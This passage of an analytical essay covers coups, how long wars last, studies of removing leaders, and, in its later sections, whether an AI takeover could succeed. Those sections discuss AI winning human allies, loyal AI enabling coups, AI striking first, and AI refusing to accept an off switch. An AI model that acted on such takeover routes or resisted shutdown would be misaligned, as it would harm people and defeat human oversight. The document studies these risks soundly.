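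Young people from the cities could learn to fight because armies already existed outside the state. Ethnic groups such as the Karen and the Kachin had fought the government in the borderlands for decades, and some of them trained and armed the newcomers. In October 2023 three ethnic armies began an offensive near the Chinese border, and in August 2024 they captured Lashio, home to one of the army's regional commands. The junta, which had begun conscription that year, then recovered some ground. China wanted its border trade back and pressed the rebels, who returned Lashio in April 2025.

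The army held elections in three stages from 28 December 2025 to 25 January 2026. It had already dissolved the National League for Democracy, and there was no voting in many areas outside its control. Its allied party won easily. On the fifth anniversary of the coup, 1 February 2026, Suu Kyi was still a prisoner, and the war, which had killed tens of thousands of people, continued in much of the country.

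The coup captured the leaders the army wanted, but organised resistance grew. Nobody seems to have the authority to end it. Suu Kyi might have persuaded many of her supporters, but the army keeps her almost entirely cut off, and the ethnic armies never took orders from her. The National Unity Government does not command all the local defence groups either. The tenth anniversary of the coup is in February 2031. Singh's theory explains well why no soldier resisted that morning, but it is about struggles inside armies and is little help in explaining a population's refusal to obey a united army.

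### When a coup turns into a civil war

The political scientist Erica De Bruin estimates in *How Coups Escalate to Civil War* (2016) that about a quarter of civil wars begin with a split in the security forces after a failed coup. Guinea-Bissau's war of 1998–99 began when a brigadier-general turned his troops against the government (Civil War Paths, *How civil wars start, and why it matters*). Coup attempts are far more common than civil wars, so most do not lead to one. In *Will there be blood* (2019), De Bruin estimates that someone dies in just under half of coup attempts.

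De Bruin expects a coup to escalate where several armed forces with separate commands are near the centre of power. Many rulers create such forces, for example presidential guards or militarised police, to protect themselves against their own armies, a practice called counterbalancing. These forces have reason to resist a coup because the new rulers may disband them. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin studied 16 attempts in detail and found that fear of being disbanded mattered more than the difficulty of including these forces in the plot.

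In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) summarises her finding that counterbalancing, or creating armed forces to rival the regular military, makes coups less likely to succeed but more likely to become civil wars. It can also provoke coups, because regular officers resent the rival force. Coup attempts are more common in the year after a ruler creates a new rival force, though she acknowledges that this may be because rulers create them when they already expect a coup. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and another in 1965 that led to civil war.

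Spain fits this account well, because the plotters did not control the police forces that helped to defeat the rising in Barcelona. Chile also had a large national police force, but by the morning of the coup the plotters had put one of their own generals in charge of it. Myanmar does not fit, because its security forces stayed together. The armed rivals there were ethnic armies that no Burmese government had ever controlled.

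An army can also break up without a coup. Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping Part II* describes research by Theodore McLauchlin, who finds that protecting a ruler from coups does not stop soldiers from going straight into rebellion, as they did in Libya and Syria in 2011.

### The staff who keep working

A coup can succeed with little force because the plotters take over a state that already works. Pinochet did not have to recruit tax collectors or judges, and Chile's supreme court quickly recognised his government. Most officials had no reason to think the junta would dismiss them. In Iraq in 2003, by contrast, American officials had to rebuild the state administration after a war and their own orders had dismantled much of it.

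A coup is in trouble when enough officials refuse to obey it. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, occupied Berlin with rebel troops. Senior civil servants would not carry out his orders, and the trade unions called a general strike. He gave up after four days. Myanmar's strikers did not bring down the junta, but they left it short of staff and money from the start.

The success rate of about half therefore applies to attackers whom soldiers and officials already recognise as part of their own state. An outside attacker lacks that advantage unless it finds someone inside to give the orders, as the United States did with Rodríguez. Some writers fear that AI-enabled coups would need no obedient staff.

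## What statistical studies find about short wars and the removal of leaders

No widely used dataset records whether a single blow brought total and lasting victory. Researchers record when a war began and ended, who won and roughly how many soldiers died. They seldom record whether one operation decided the war, and hardly ever whether the result still held ten years later. The most relevant studies examine how long wars last, whether surprise shortens them, and what happens to wars and armed groups after the loss of a leader.

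### How long wars last

The standard list of wars between states comes from the Correlates of War project, begun at the University of Michigan in the 1960s. Version 4.0 lists 95 such wars from 1816 to 2007, each with at least 1,000 deaths in battle. By a rough count from their start and end dates, a little over a third ended within three months, about half within five months and about seven in ten within a year. About one in seven lasted more than two years, including both world wars, Korea, Vietnam and the war between Iran and Iraq.

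Many of the short wars settled little. El Salvador and Honduras fought for about four days in 1969 before other countries in the Americas arranged a ceasefire, and neither government fell. China withdrew from Vietnam after four weeks in 1979, and both sides claimed victory. The Soviet invasion of Hungary in November 1956 is probably the best example on the list of a quick and complete success. Soviet troops, many already stationed in the country, overthrew the prime minister, Imre Nagy, and broke most armed resistance in about a week. The government they installed was still in power ten years later.

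The list also leaves out some of the most successful sudden attacks, because too few people died in them. When Soviet-led forces occupied Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the Czechoslovak army had orders not to fight, so the invasion does not count as a war. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 would not qualify either. An estimate of how often sudden attacks work would therefore be too low if it were based only on wars.

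### The chance that a war ends next month

Researchers who study the length of wars usually work with the hazard rate, the chance that a war ends in the next month, given that it has lasted until now. Suppose this chance is always 5 per cent. Of 100 wars, 95 are still going after one month, about 90 after two and about 86 after three, so about 14 have ended. If the monthly chance is a constant *h*, the share of wars that have ended after *n* months is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

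The 5 per cent figure is only an example, and it is too low for the wars on the Correlates of War list. Half of those wars ended within five months, as a constant 13 per cent chance of ending each month would give.

| Share of wars ended within | 5% a month | 13% a month | Correlates of War list (rough count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14% | 34% | a little over a third |
| 12 months | 46% | 81% | about 70% |
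| 24 months | 71% | 96% | about 85% |

If 13 per cent of ongoing wars ended each month, only 4 in 100 would last more than two years, but about 15 in 100 on the list did. One possible reason is that wars become harder to stop the longer they last, because each side wants gains that justify its losses. Another is that some wars are easier to end than others from the start. If 50 wars each had a 30 per cent chance of ending each month and another 50 had a 5 per cent chance, 17.5 per cent of all the wars would end in the first month. After a year, nearly all the wars in the first group would be over, and the monthly rate among the remaining wars would have fallen to under 6 per cent, although no single war had become harder to end.

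The correct explanation matters for planning an attack. If wars become harder to end the longer they last, an attacker who wins slightly faster may avoid a long war altogether. If short and long wars differ from the start, the attacker's main problem is predicting which kind he is about to begin.

### Surprise and the length of wars

In *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985* (1996), D. Scott Bennett and Allan Stam tested these ideas by using hazard analysis to estimate how each war's features changed its chance of ending. These features included the two sides' strategies, the terrain, military capabilities, type of government, mobilisation and strategic surprise.

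Strategy and terrain strongly affected how long wars lasted. Stam sorts strategies into manoeuvre (breaking the enemy's ability to fight as a unit, as German tanks did in France), attrition (destroying the enemy's forces piece by piece) and punishment (making the war more painful for the enemy until he gives up, as guerrillas do). Wars of manoeuvre tended to be shortest and wars of punishment longest, and rough terrain made wars longer. The balance of forces and other measures of military power explained more about a war's length than the type of government did.

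They also found that, on average, strategic surprise had little effect on how long wars lasted. Nor were wars "duration dependent", meaning that once the model takes account of the kind of war, knowing how long it has already lasted adds little to a prediction of when it will end. This supports the idea that wars differ from the start.

Surprise may still help an attacker to win without making the war any shorter, since the study measures how long wars lasted. The average may also hide two opposite effects, since Israel's surprise attack in 1967 was followed by a six-day war and Japan's in 1941 by nearly four years of fighting. Attackers who choose surprise often expect to lose a fair fight, as Egypt did in 1973, and their wars might have been even longer without it. Surprise can also help a strategy succeed, as in 1940, when it allowed German tanks to cross the Meuse before the French could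 stop them. A model that includes manoeuvre as a separate variable may attribute the whole result to manoeuvre. The finding is better evidence against the belief that surprise alone will end a war early than against the usefulness of surprise in general.

*Revisiting predictions of war duration* (2009) corrected errors in the predictive accuracy reported in the 1996 article. It also introduced a measure of how much a model reduces error compared with a naive guess. For example, if guessing the same length for every war were wrong by ten months on average, and the model were wrong by eight, the model would have reduced the error by a fifth. By this measure, the 1996 model still did significantly better than the naive guess. That makes it useful for identifying which features matter, but not necessarily reliable for any one war.

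A forecast of how long a war will last depends on the strategy the forecaster expects the defender to use. In 2006 Bennett and Stam published such a forecast for the war in Iraq, using their model. Iraq's regular army collapsed within about three weeks, as a model of conventional war between such unequal opponents would predict. The last American troops left in December 2011, almost nine years after the invasion, and guerrilla war had filled most of that time. The model can account for a long war if someone enters a guerrilla strategy, but American planners did not expect that strategy in early 2003.

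### Stronger states and longer wars

These averages may not settle what a much stronger attacker could do. Mark Briffa, a biologist who studies how animals fight, tested whether war length depends on power in the way that the length of contests between animals does. *What Determines the Duration of War?* (Briffa 2014) analysed 44 wars between 1823 and 2003 that had two states and a clear winner.

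He wanted to know how losers decide to give up. In some animal contests, the loser compares itself with its opponent and leaves when it sees that it is weaker. If states did this, wars would be shorter when the winner was stronger, because the loser would notice sooner. In other contests, each animal fights until it can bear no more. If states did this instead, wars would last longer when the loser was stronger, because it could bear more.

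Briffa measured power mainly with an index that combines population, armed forces, military spending, energy use and iron and steel production. Stronger states were more likely to win, but the stronger the winner or the loser was, the longer the war lasted. Wars tended to be shorter when the gap in strength was large, but by this index the pattern was not statistically significant. Briffa concludes that losers did not decide when to give up by comparing their own strength with the enemy's. Wars look more like contests of endurance, which winners sometimes continue longer than they need to.

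Briffa estimated the effects of the winner's power and the loser's power separately because the two were correlated. Strong states often fight other strong states, so a strong winner may have had a long war because it faced a strong loser. The sample also leaves out wars fought by coalitions, including the First World War and the Six-Day War. The study still shows that power alone has not reliably brought quick surrender. Many losers fought on even though they could have seen from the figures that they would probably lose.

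### Why losers fight on

Political scientists have two main explanations for why states keep fighting when a deal would leave both better off. The first is that each side has private information about its strength or its will to fight. Battles reveal this information, and once the sides agree about who is stronger, they can settle.

The second explanation is a commitment problem, in which neither side can trust the other to keep a deal once the balance of power changes. Japan's planners in 1941 expected their navy to fall far behind the American one within three years. The Americans could have promised not to take advantage of this, but nothing would have held them to the promise in 1944. Japan therefore had a reason to fight while it was relatively strong, even if both governments agreed exactly on the strength of the two navies.

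Alex Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013) argues that most short wars arise from disagreements about strength, and the long, destructive ones from commitment problems. Fighting clears up disagreements about strength fairly quickly, but it does much less to solve a commitment problem, because the defender's promises remain as unreliable as before. The side that fears a future threat therefore aims for complete victory, so that the enemy can't threaten it again. The other side may also decide that its enemy is aggressive by nature and refuse any deal, as Roosevelt did when he demanded unconditional surrender.

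Weisiger's argument fits the cases well. In 1866 Bismarck wanted Austria out of German affairs and could stop when it agreed, but Hitler wanted to destroy the Soviet state, so Soviet leaders had nothing to gain from surrendering. The argument also suggests a difficulty for anyone planning a knockout blow, since total aims are the usual reason for wanting one and they remove the victim's best reason to stop fighting. It is less useful for predicting which kind of war is coming, because governments often hide their aims or change them after early victories.

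Virginia Page Fortna found in *Where Have All the Victories Gone?* that since 1945 fewer wars between states have ended with a clear winner, and more have ended in a draw or a ceasefire. In civil wars the change came later, after the Cold War. One likely reason is that outside powers now step in sooner, as the Security Council did in June 1967. A ceasefire imposed from outside can make a war shorter but its result less decisive, so the large number of short wars since 1945 does not show that knockout blows have become easier.

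### Comparing leaders who died with leaders who escaped

Studies of leader removal face a severe selection effect because governments choose when to attack enemy leaders. They may strike when they are close to winning and have good informers, or when they are losing and desperate. If a rebellion collapses after its leader dies, the death may have caused the collapse, or the government's growing strength may have caused both.

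The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided much of this problem by comparing successful assassination attempts with failed ones. They collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the target. Whether an attempt succeeds is largely luck. Hitler, for example, escaped a bomb in a Munich beer hall in November 1939 because he finished his speech early and left 13 minutes before it exploded. The two groups should therefore be similar in other respects, and later differences between them are probably due to the leader's death.

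Jones and Olken found that countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Their results for war were mixed. Johnston's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Counterinsurgency Campaigns* (2010) reports that a change of national leader could make an intense war more likely to end, but could also make new, low-intensity conflicts more likely to break out. The estimates for war are less certain than the one for democracy because they rest on the few attempts made in wartime.

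Patrick Johnston applied the same method to rebel leaders and published his final results in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012). He studied 90 campaigns against insurgents between 1975 and 2003 and found 118 attempts to kill or capture the top leader, 46 of which succeeded. Raids and sweeps removed the leader in 64 per cent of cases, shootings in 44 per cent and bombs in 29 per cent. He excluded rumoured plots and operations where the leader had already fled, because those failures were not due to chance.

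Some attempts to kill leaders nearly succeeded. In 1916 the American general John Pershing hired a local team that poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa. Villa drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill. During Russia's first war in Chechnya, agents hid explosives in the car due to carry the Chechen leader, Dzhokhar Dudayev, to a conference, but his plans changed shortly beforehand and he rode with another driver.

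Johnston then checked whether the successes and failures were similar. In the year before the attempt, governments in both groups had similar wealth, armies and degrees of democracy, and the fighting took place in similar terrain at similar distances from the capital. The only noticeable difference was that governments that succeeded tended to have larger populations, and this difference disappeared in most of his further tests.

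The effect he estimates is the difference between two averages:

β = E[*y* | success] − E[*y* | failure]

With the other factors in the model held constant, campaigns were 27 percentage points more likely to end in the same year when the attack succeeded. The standard error was about 8 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 42 points. Governments were also 32 points more likely to defeat the insurgents that year.

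These effects are large, but removing a leader was far from certain to end a campaign. In an ordinary year, about 9 per cent of the campaigns in Johnston's study ended. If the rate was about the same after a failed attempt, roughly 36 per cent ended in a year when the leader was removed. Attempts failed in 61 per cent of cases, so ordering one raised the chance of ending the campaign that year by about 10 or 11 percentage points on average, if a failed attempt did no harm.

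Comparing successful and failed attempts could exaggerate the benefit of success, because a failed attempt may itself do harm, for example by killing civilians and bringing the insurgents recruits. Johnston tried to separate the benefit of success from the harm of failure by also comparing years with attempts to similar years without them. He found that most of the effect came from the successes, but he admits that this evidence is weaker because governments choose when to strike. In the 2010 version he also found fewer deaths after successful removals. The evidence on the number of insurgent attacks was less conclusive, and in one estimate attacks rose slightly.

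Johnston warns that decapitation works best as part of a wider campaign and is no "silver bullet". Results also differ greatly from case to case. The Shining Path, a Maoist movement in Peru, declined quickly after police captured its leader, Abimael Guzmán, in 1992. Russian forces finally killed Dudayev in April 1996, but four months later the Chechens retook Grozny and Russia agreed to withdraw.

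### Whether armed groups survive without their leaders

Bryan Price, an American army officer, instead studied how long terrorist groups survive. His *Targeting Top Terrorists*, also published in 2012, covers 207 groups active between 1970 and 2008. He included only groups that had made at least four attacks and killed at least one person, and counted a group as having ended once it had gone two years without an attack.

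Seventy of the groups were still active in 2008, so nobody knew how long they would last. A simple average would have to leave them out or pretend that they had ended. Price used a survival model, a tool that medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. His version, the Cox model, can be written as:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(β′*x*)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the basic risk that a group that has reached age *t* will end. The second part raises or lowers that risk according to the group's features *x*, such as its size, its ideology and whether it has lost its leader.

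*Article Review 15* (Jordan, 2012), which reviews both articles, reports Price's finding that groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as groups that had not. But a group with a 4 per cent chance of ending each year would have a chance of about 14 to 24 per cent after losing its leader, so it would probably still survive the year. Price's data suggest that about 30 per cent of groups ended within two years of losing a leader.

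His raw counts, before any statistical adjustment, look less dramatic:

| Type of group | Ended, among groups that lost a leader | Ended, among groups that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 49 of 55 | 15 of 19 |
| Nationalist | 23 of 36 | 23 of 38 |
| Religious | 17 of 36 | 4 of 17 |
| All 207 groups | 93 of 131 (71%) | 44 of 76 (58%) |

The total includes six right-wing groups, all of which ended. The difference between 71 and 58 per cent could understate or overstate the effect of losing a leader. A group that collapses in its first year has had little time to lose a leader, so groups that never lost one look more fragile. A government that is crushing a group will often catch its leader, which makes the loss look more important than it was. The survival model can correct for the first problem by accounting for a group's age, but neither it nor the table can fully remove the second.

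Price explains the effect by noting that terrorist groups are violent and secretive, and that their members join for a cause more than for pay. Leaders therefore keep much of what they know in their heads, and successors struggle to inspire the same loyalty. *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, an International Security policy brief on his work, advises governments to strike early in a group's life, because losing a leader has little or no effect on its survival after about 20 years.

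### Why Johnston and Jordan disagree

Jenna Jordan, a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had reached the opposite conclusion in *When Heads Roll* (2009). She collected 298 cases in which governments captured or killed leaders of armed groups between 1945 and 2004. She called decapitation "a misguided strategy" because she found that groups that lost leaders were no more likely to collapse than others, and some were less likely to. Her later book, *Leadership Decapitation* (2019), examines more than a thousand cases and argues that a group's organisation, ideology and popular support decide whether it survives.

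Much of the disagreement comes from what each of them measures. Johnston measures whether a government's campaign ended, or ended in victory, in the year of the attempt. Jordan measures whether the group stopped operating within two years. If a government wins its campaign but remnants of the group keep setting off bombs, the case would count as a success for Johnston and a failure for Jordan. Price thinks two years is too short a test, and compares it to rejecting chemotherapy because the first months are painful. Jordan replies that if a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else may have caused it to end.

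Johnston and Jordan also make different comparisons. Johnston compares leaders who were hit with leaders who escaped. Jordan thinks a proper test needs groups that never lost a leader, since a group that survived one attempt may have lost a leader in another. But comparing groups brings back the selection effect, because governments put their best hunters on the most dangerous groups, which are also the most likely to survive. Johnston's method is better for finding out what a leader's death causes, and Jordan's is closer to the practical question of whether a policy of hunting leaders is worthwhile.

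The samples differ too. Johnston included insurgent groups whether or not they attacked civilians, while most datasets of terrorist groups include only those that did. His data end in 2003, so, as Jordan points out, he missed many of the strikes that followed the invasion of Iraq, when many groups survived the loss of leaders. He also counted only top leaders, who may matter more than the middle-ranking ones the United States often targets.

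These choices affect some of the findings. Johnston found that removing leaders had a larger effect in campaigns that had lasted longer, whereas Price and Jordan found that older groups withstood the loss of a leader better. Jordan suggests that Johnston's dividing line of ten years was too early to show the change at 20 years. Price found nationalist groups more resilient than religious ones, while Jordan's 2009 article had found religious groups highly resistant. Johnston and Jordan found killing leaders more effective than capturing them, but Price found no difference.

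The findings of all three are probably consistent with the view that removing a leader often weakens a young organisation that depends on one person, but does much less damage to an old one with an administration, a base of supporters and rules for choosing the next leader. A state is usually the second kind of organisation and far larger, which is a reason to be careful about applying results for rebel groups to governments.

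### Removing governments from the air or by invasion

The evidence on states is less encouraging for attackers. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), Robert Pape studied attempts to force governments to concede by bombing. He argues that bombing works mainly when it convinces a government that its army will lose, and that punishing civilians seldom works. He judges that targeting leaders "has never been effective", in reply to John Warden, an American air force colonel who thought that striking the leadership could often decide a war.

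Pape argued that decapitation never works because individuals are hard to find and kill, their deaths change policy less than attackers expect, and nobody can predict who will succeed them in wartime. The first reason looks weaker now that attackers can find a leader in the first hour of a war, as they did in Tehran in 2026. The other two hold up better, since the attackers in Iran could not choose the successor. But Pape's cases are weak evidence for "never", because air forces rarely managed to kill a head of state before 2000, and the cases mostly show that strikes fail when they miss.

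When an invader does remove a government, the result often does not last. In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Alexander Downes studied about 120 leaders whom foreign powers had overthrown since 1816. By his counts, which have changed as he revised the data, a third or more of the countries had a civil war within ten years. He gives two reasons. An invasion can break up the defeated army without disarming it, as in Iraq. The new ruler also has to please both the foreign power that installed him and the people he governs, and they want different things. If he obeys the foreign power, he provokes rebellion at home, and if he doesn't, it may turn against him.

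Downes finds that installing a new leader raises the risk of civil war, while restoring a ruler whom someone else had recently overthrown does not. Restored rulers already have supporters and officials who know them. Countries that attract foreign intervention are also often unstable to begin with. Downes tries to allow for this selection effect by comparing them with similar countries that nobody invaded, but some of the effect probably remains.

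### Applying averages to an unusual attacker

Every figure here comes from attackers who chose to attack, with the weapons and knowledge of their time. Jones and Olken's data end in 2004 and Price's in 2008, so none of these studies covers the capture of Maduro or the killing of Khamenei. The averages can still help in judging an attacker unlike any of these, if one separates what depends on the attacker from what depends on the victim.

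The 39 per cent success rate that Johnston found for attempts to remove leaders depends largely on the attacker, and better intelligence and more accurate weapons could raise it a good deal. The effect of losing a leader depended much more on the organisation, on whether it had a successor whom people would obey and whether its fighters could carry on without orders. Even if every attempt succeeded, on Johnston's figures more than half of the campaigns would still continue into the next year.

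Johnston's data concern the loss of one top leader, or a few who shared command. They include no campaign in which an attacker removed the leader and every possible successor at once. The strikes on Iran came closer to that than anything he studied, and the state kept fighting, but we cannot tell from one case what would happen if an attacker also destroyed the communications and the lower commands. Briffa's strongest winners were ordinary states that had to supply armies over distance, so we cannot simply extend his results to an attacker many times stronger than they were.

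A short record of failures also does not show that success is very unlikely. Suppose that 20 attackers of some kind had tried and all had failed. If the attempts were independent and each had a 14 per cent chance of success, 20 failures in a row would still happen about one time in 20. So those 20 failures could not show that the next attempt had less than, say, a one in ten chance.

There is no success rate to calculate for a kind of attacker that has never tried. An estimate has to rest on the reasons behind the averages and on whether those reasons would still apply. For instance, a victim's ability to replace its leaders should matter whoever attacks, unless the attacker can reach the replacements too.

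## Would the record hold for an attack by AI?

An AI would probably begin in one laboratory, with little money and no army. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses the Spanish conquests as counterexamples to the common view that such an AI could take over the world only if it became stronger than everyone else combined. Cortés and Pizarro had a tiny share of their opponents' resources, knew little about the countries they invaded and fought other Spaniards along the way. Kokotajlo thinks their weapons gave them an advantage, but not an overwhelming one. He concludes that a takeover by an AI only somewhat more capable than its opponents is less implausible than people tend to think.

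### Conquest as a way of winning allies

His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo had predicted from the other two cases that a third would exist, and he found Afonso by searching for one on the morning he began writing. This successful prediction is a weak defence against the selection effect, because anyone who looks for successful conquerors will find some. Three such conquests from one corner of Europe within a generation do suggest that the Europeans had a real advantage, but they don't show how often a small force with that advantage would win.

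Kokotajlo attributes the advantage partly to technology and partly to "strategic and diplomatic cunning", which he thinks came from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. He doubts that 500 Mexican warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered the country.

He took the idea further in a talk a few months later, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. "Military takeover is a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you," he said. The conqueror offers people a leader to rally behind and beats his rivals one at a time, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. For AI, this suggests a war between people who take an AI's advice and people who don't, which ends with the AI advisers in charge.

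Kokotajlo argues that a weak attacker can win, but not that it can win with a single blow. The conquerors he describes gained power in a series of episodes, and their opponents resisted for most of that time. Someone could accept everything he says about Cortés and still expect people to go on fighting after an AI's first attack.

Critics have made three main objections.

**Disease.** Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting, argued that epidemics had destroyed the American empires and that weapons and strategy had mattered much less. Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had resistance to the same diseases, until the nineteenth century. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. He replied that Afonso had no epidemic to help him, and that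 even an empire that had lost nine people in ten would have outnumbered the Spaniards many times over. Barnett answered that a society with such losses would also have lost its chain of command.

Barnett is right that counting the survivors is not enough. But Cortés had won over the Tlaxcalans and entered Tenochtitlan before smallpox arrived, and after the disease killed one Mexica ruler, the Mexica kept fighting under another. Barnett's case is stronger for Peru, where an epidemic probably started the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

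**Failed expeditions.** At the talk a listener asked about would-be conquerors who failed. Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas and starved, and said Cortés and Pizarro nearly did too. He added that the Americas had no other empires on the scale of the two they conquered. But if Cortés and Pizarro came close to starving, they owed much of their success to luck, and an estimate of the odds should include men like Narváez, who lost nearly his whole force in Florida.

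The third objection is that consolidation was slow. In the discussion after the talk, one commenter said that the Spaniards ruled through native lords at first, took a very long time to gain direct control, and faced native rebellions in Mexico until 1933. Another doubted that newly conquered land paid for itself within a generation. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés's army was 98 per cent native even before Tenochtitlan fell, and that he used native troops to attack neighbouring states immediately afterwards. An attacker could therefore use one conquest to make the next before the first was secure, though the rebellions show that resistance continued.

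### A coup without supporters

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, takes the 1973 coup in Chile as the precedent for a sudden loss of control to AI. The plotters conspired in secret, an established political system lost control quickly, and Allende could do little once the armed forces had turned against him. Chin notes that only humans carried out the coup, but thinks a sufficiently autonomous AI might one day organise something similar remotely.

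That difference matters more than Chin acknowledges. Chile's resistance collapsed because soldiers and officials recognised the junta's right to command them. An AI that seized the presidential palace would not inherit that right, so it would have to get people to obey it some other way or manage without them.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is mainly about the risk that a person or small group uses AI to seize a state. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. If governments replaced enough of these people with AI systems loyal to one leader, that leader could stage a coup without persuading anyone. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve little, because machines would do the strikers' work. The new ruler could even replace the people who had helped him.

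If machines built to obey one person replaced officers and civil servants, they would not join whichever side they expected to win, as Singh found officers do in coups. Replacing staff with machines would also remove much of the pressure that Myanmar's strikers put on the junta by leaving it short of staff. It would not in itself remove resistance like that of Myanmar's ethnic armies, which were never part of the state and did not depend on anyone inside it disobeying.

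The argument rests on conditions that do not yet hold. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills needed to seize power, and most of the routes it describes also require armed forces to have widely deployed autonomous systems. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. This arrangement resembles the rival armed forces De Bruin studied. If her findings carry over from human soldiers to machines, the policy would make such coups less likely to succeed, but an attempt might be more likely to become a civil war.

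### The sceptical argument in premises

The historical record also supports an argument against the idea that one sudden attack by AI would end human resistance:

1. A single blow has seldom ended resistance for long unless someone the fighters obeyed could tell them to stop, or the attacker went on to consolidate its rule.
2. An attack by AI would be like the historical attacks in the respects that explain this.
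3. So people would probably go on resisting after a sudden attack by AI.

Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that humanity would survive an attack by AI, since people can resist for a long time and still lose. The Mexica fought on for more than a year after the Spaniards seized Moctezuma, but they lost their city.

The first premise summarizes the cases fairly, though the sample includes only attacks that somebody chose to make. The claim that an AI attack would be similar is much more doubtful. The comparison seems to hold in some respects and fail in others, and some of the differences seem to make things worse for the defenders.

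### An attacker with no use for subjects

Nearly all the victors in these cases needed something from the people they beat. The Spaniards wanted tribute and labour, and Bismarck wanted a neighbour who would accept his terms. Even Hitler, who meant to kill or starve millions of Soviet citizens, forced others to work in German factories. Victors had to consolidate their power because they wanted to rule people who were still alive and could rebel.

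Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect a different kind of attacker. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains their reasoning. Companies cannot tell what goals training has given their AI systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the result would be a mind with strange goals and little reason to keep people around. They compare a fight between humanity and such an AI to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military", and call the chapter about it "We'd Lose" (online *Resources for Chapter 6*).

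If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the AI's goals, the evidence from occupations such as those of Iraq and Denmark doesn't apply, because it shows what defeated people do when they survive. An attacker that left no survivors would face no insurgency and need no local allies, so the difficulty of governing Baghdad doesn't answer their argument.

The record still bears on whether such an attacker could achieve its aims. The attacker would have to be far more thorough than any in the cases. Germany planned to destroy the Red Army in a few weeks, but half of that army was outside the area Germany attacked. Like Hitler in the Soviet Union, an attacker with total aims also gives its victims no reason to stop fighting.

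Kraus doubts that a superintelligence would succeed for similar reasons. He points out that intelligence is not the same as power. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable that gets past one obstacle after another, and Kraus sees each obstacle as a place where more careful companies or governments could have stopped it. He also questions how fast even a very capable AI could advance science, since some things have to be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would learn far more from existing data and simulations than people can. They and Kraus disagree about what such an AI could do, but neither side has evidence from a mind of that kind, and military history offers little evidence on the question.

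### Who could surrender, and who could help

Humanity has no single government that could surrender for everyone. The United Nations has 193 member states, and none of them could order the others to stop fighting. An attacker who wanted a quick surrender, like the one Germany got from King Christian X of Denmark and his ministers in 1940, would have to obtain it from many governments separately. If it destroyed a government, it might be left with nobody to make peace with, as Bismarck was in September 1870 after he had beaten Napoleon III. In this respect the sceptical argument holds better for a worldwide attack than for most of the historical ones.

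The same division makes organised resistance harder, because no command covers the whole world. An attacker could deal with states one at a time, as the Spaniards dealt with Atahualpa's generals. It could offer some states terms to stay out of the fight or, if Kokotajlo is right about allies, to join its side.

Defeated countries have also depended on help from outside. Britain armed the Danish resistance, Allied armies freed France, and the Taliban recovered in Pakistan. Lithuania's partisans fought the Soviet Union with little foreign help and lost within about a decade. If an attack reached every country at once, nobody would be left outside to help, which would remove the most common reason occupations failed. This is the largest weakness in the sceptical argument, and it doesn't depend on how clever the AI is. An attack on only part of the world would leave that help available.

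### Why a deal would be hard to reach

Fighting has often stopped because the loser accepted an offer. We can use the bargaining model of war, which treats two opponents as dividing a pot of resources, to examine whether an AI and its human opponents could reach such an agreement. If side A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a share *d* of the pot, A can expect *p*(1 − *d*) of the pot from fighting and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If the chances are even and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 0.4. The range of such splits is as wide as *d*, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

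In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to AI and gives three reasons why a deal that would suit both sides might still fail.

The two sides may disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the pot from fighting, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely because tests of AI are a poor guide to military strength, the two sides may analyse evidence differently, and there is no earlier war between them to learn from. People may also refuse to believe that they could bargain with an AI.

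The balance of power may change quickly. If AI systems are improving, people have reason to fear that any agreement will be worthless in a few years, which gives them a motive to strike early. An AI that expects this has a motive to strike first. Some compromises would also shift the balance. For example, an AI that agreed to let people keep a way to switch it off would become weaker, so a dispute over the switch is hard to settle by compromise.

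The sides may also lack what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, obvious limits that each side expects the other to respect. Human enemies have spared civilians, prisoners or cities partly because both sides had them to lose. An AI might have none of these. Goldstein uses a simple game to show the effect:

| | Other side fights a total war | Other side fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
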